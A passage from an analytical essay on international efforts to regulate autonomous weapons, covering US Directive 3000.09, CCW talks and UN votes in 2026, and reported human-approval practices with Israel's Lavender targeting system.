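Existing law applies to autonomous weapons, but no treaty deals with them specifically. The US Department of Defense regulates its own through Directive 3000.09. The 2023 version required designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", and made most new systems pass a review by senior officials, but it did not ban autonomous weapons. The word "appropriate" leaves room for judgements made in advance, as Zając proposes.

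The main international talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty with 128 member states that restricts weapons such as mines and blinding lasers. A group of government experts worked from 2024 to 2026 on the elements of a possible agreement. In August 2026, the ICRC's *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) described the main provisions of their draft:

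- a ban on using weapons whose effects the user cannot anticipate and limit as the law requires;
- a requirement for human judgement and control;
- requirements that the weapons be predictable, reliable, traceable and explainable;
- testing in realistic and varied conditions.

A weapon that settled hard choices by a random draw would have trouble meeting the predictability requirement. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) supported the draft but wanted two additions. One would ban weapons triggered by a person's presence. The other, which earlier drafts contained, would limit targets to objects that are military by nature, such as tanks and warships.

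*Why is the world struggling to regulate 'killer robots'?* (Anews, 2026) reports that the experts reached consensus on the elements but did not decide whether an agreement should be binding. They also interpret the text differently. In a UN transcript, Türkiye says the text's references to human judgement create no new legal standard and do not require constant human control. Under that interpretation, a limit that a commander sets before launch could be enough.

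Most governments want to go further. Excélsior's *Los países enfrentan el desafío de regular los "robots asesinos"* reports that 163 states voted on 29 October 2026 for a resolution calling for negotiations on rules for autonomous weapons, in the UN General Assembly's First Committee, which handles disarmament. The United States, Russia, Israel, North Korea and Belarus voted against, and nine states abstained, including China.

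The convention's members met in Geneva in November for their review conference, where any one of them could block a decision. Brazil, Austria and five other countries proposed starting negotiations on binding rules, but this failed, according to CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks*. The United States had suggested a five-year process towards a non-binding text. The conference instead gave the experts two years to develop an agreement and recommend whether it should be binding (Anews, *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation*, 2026).

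In February 2026, Anthropic refused to drop its restrictions on the US military's use of its models for fully autonomous weapons and for mass surveillance of Americans. The Pentagon responded by labelling the company a supply-chain risk. Anthropic said it restricted use in fully autonomous weapons because current models were not reliable enough. Better models could remove that objection, but Eckersley's would apply however reliable the models became.

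### When a person approves each target

Many military systems recommend targets and leave the attack to people. The ICRC's position paper on autonomous weapons excludes such decision-support tools, because a person still chooses to use force. But that person may do little more than confirm what the software suggests.

In April 2024 the journalist Yuval Abraham reported in *+972 Magazine* that the Israeli army had used a system called Lavender to mark tens of thousands of men in Gaza as suspected militants. Intelligence officers told him they sometimes spent about 20 seconds on a target before approving a strike, mainly to check that it was a man. They also said that in the first weeks of the war the army allowed up to 15 or 20 civilian deaths for a junior militant, and more than 100 for a senior commander. The army denied using AI to identify militants. It described the system as a database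 for cross-checking intelligence, and said its procedures required an assessment of advantage and civilian harm for each target.

If the officers' account is accurate, the limits worked like Zając's price tags, except that they were set by a militant's rank instead of a type of equipment. A person approved every attack, but someone had already made most of the moral judgement by setting a number for a whole category of people. Requiring human approval would not have changed that number.

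A tool built on a partial order could show the officer the range of exchange rates at which a strike fails, instead of a single verdict. That would help little for an officer with only 20 seconds to decide, especially since people tend to follow automated advice. The tool might help more if it recommended only strikes that pass at every permissible rate, and officers had to justify any other strike to a superior in writing. The army could still choose a lenient range, but investigators would have a record of the range, who set it, and how often officers approved strikes the tool had not recommended.
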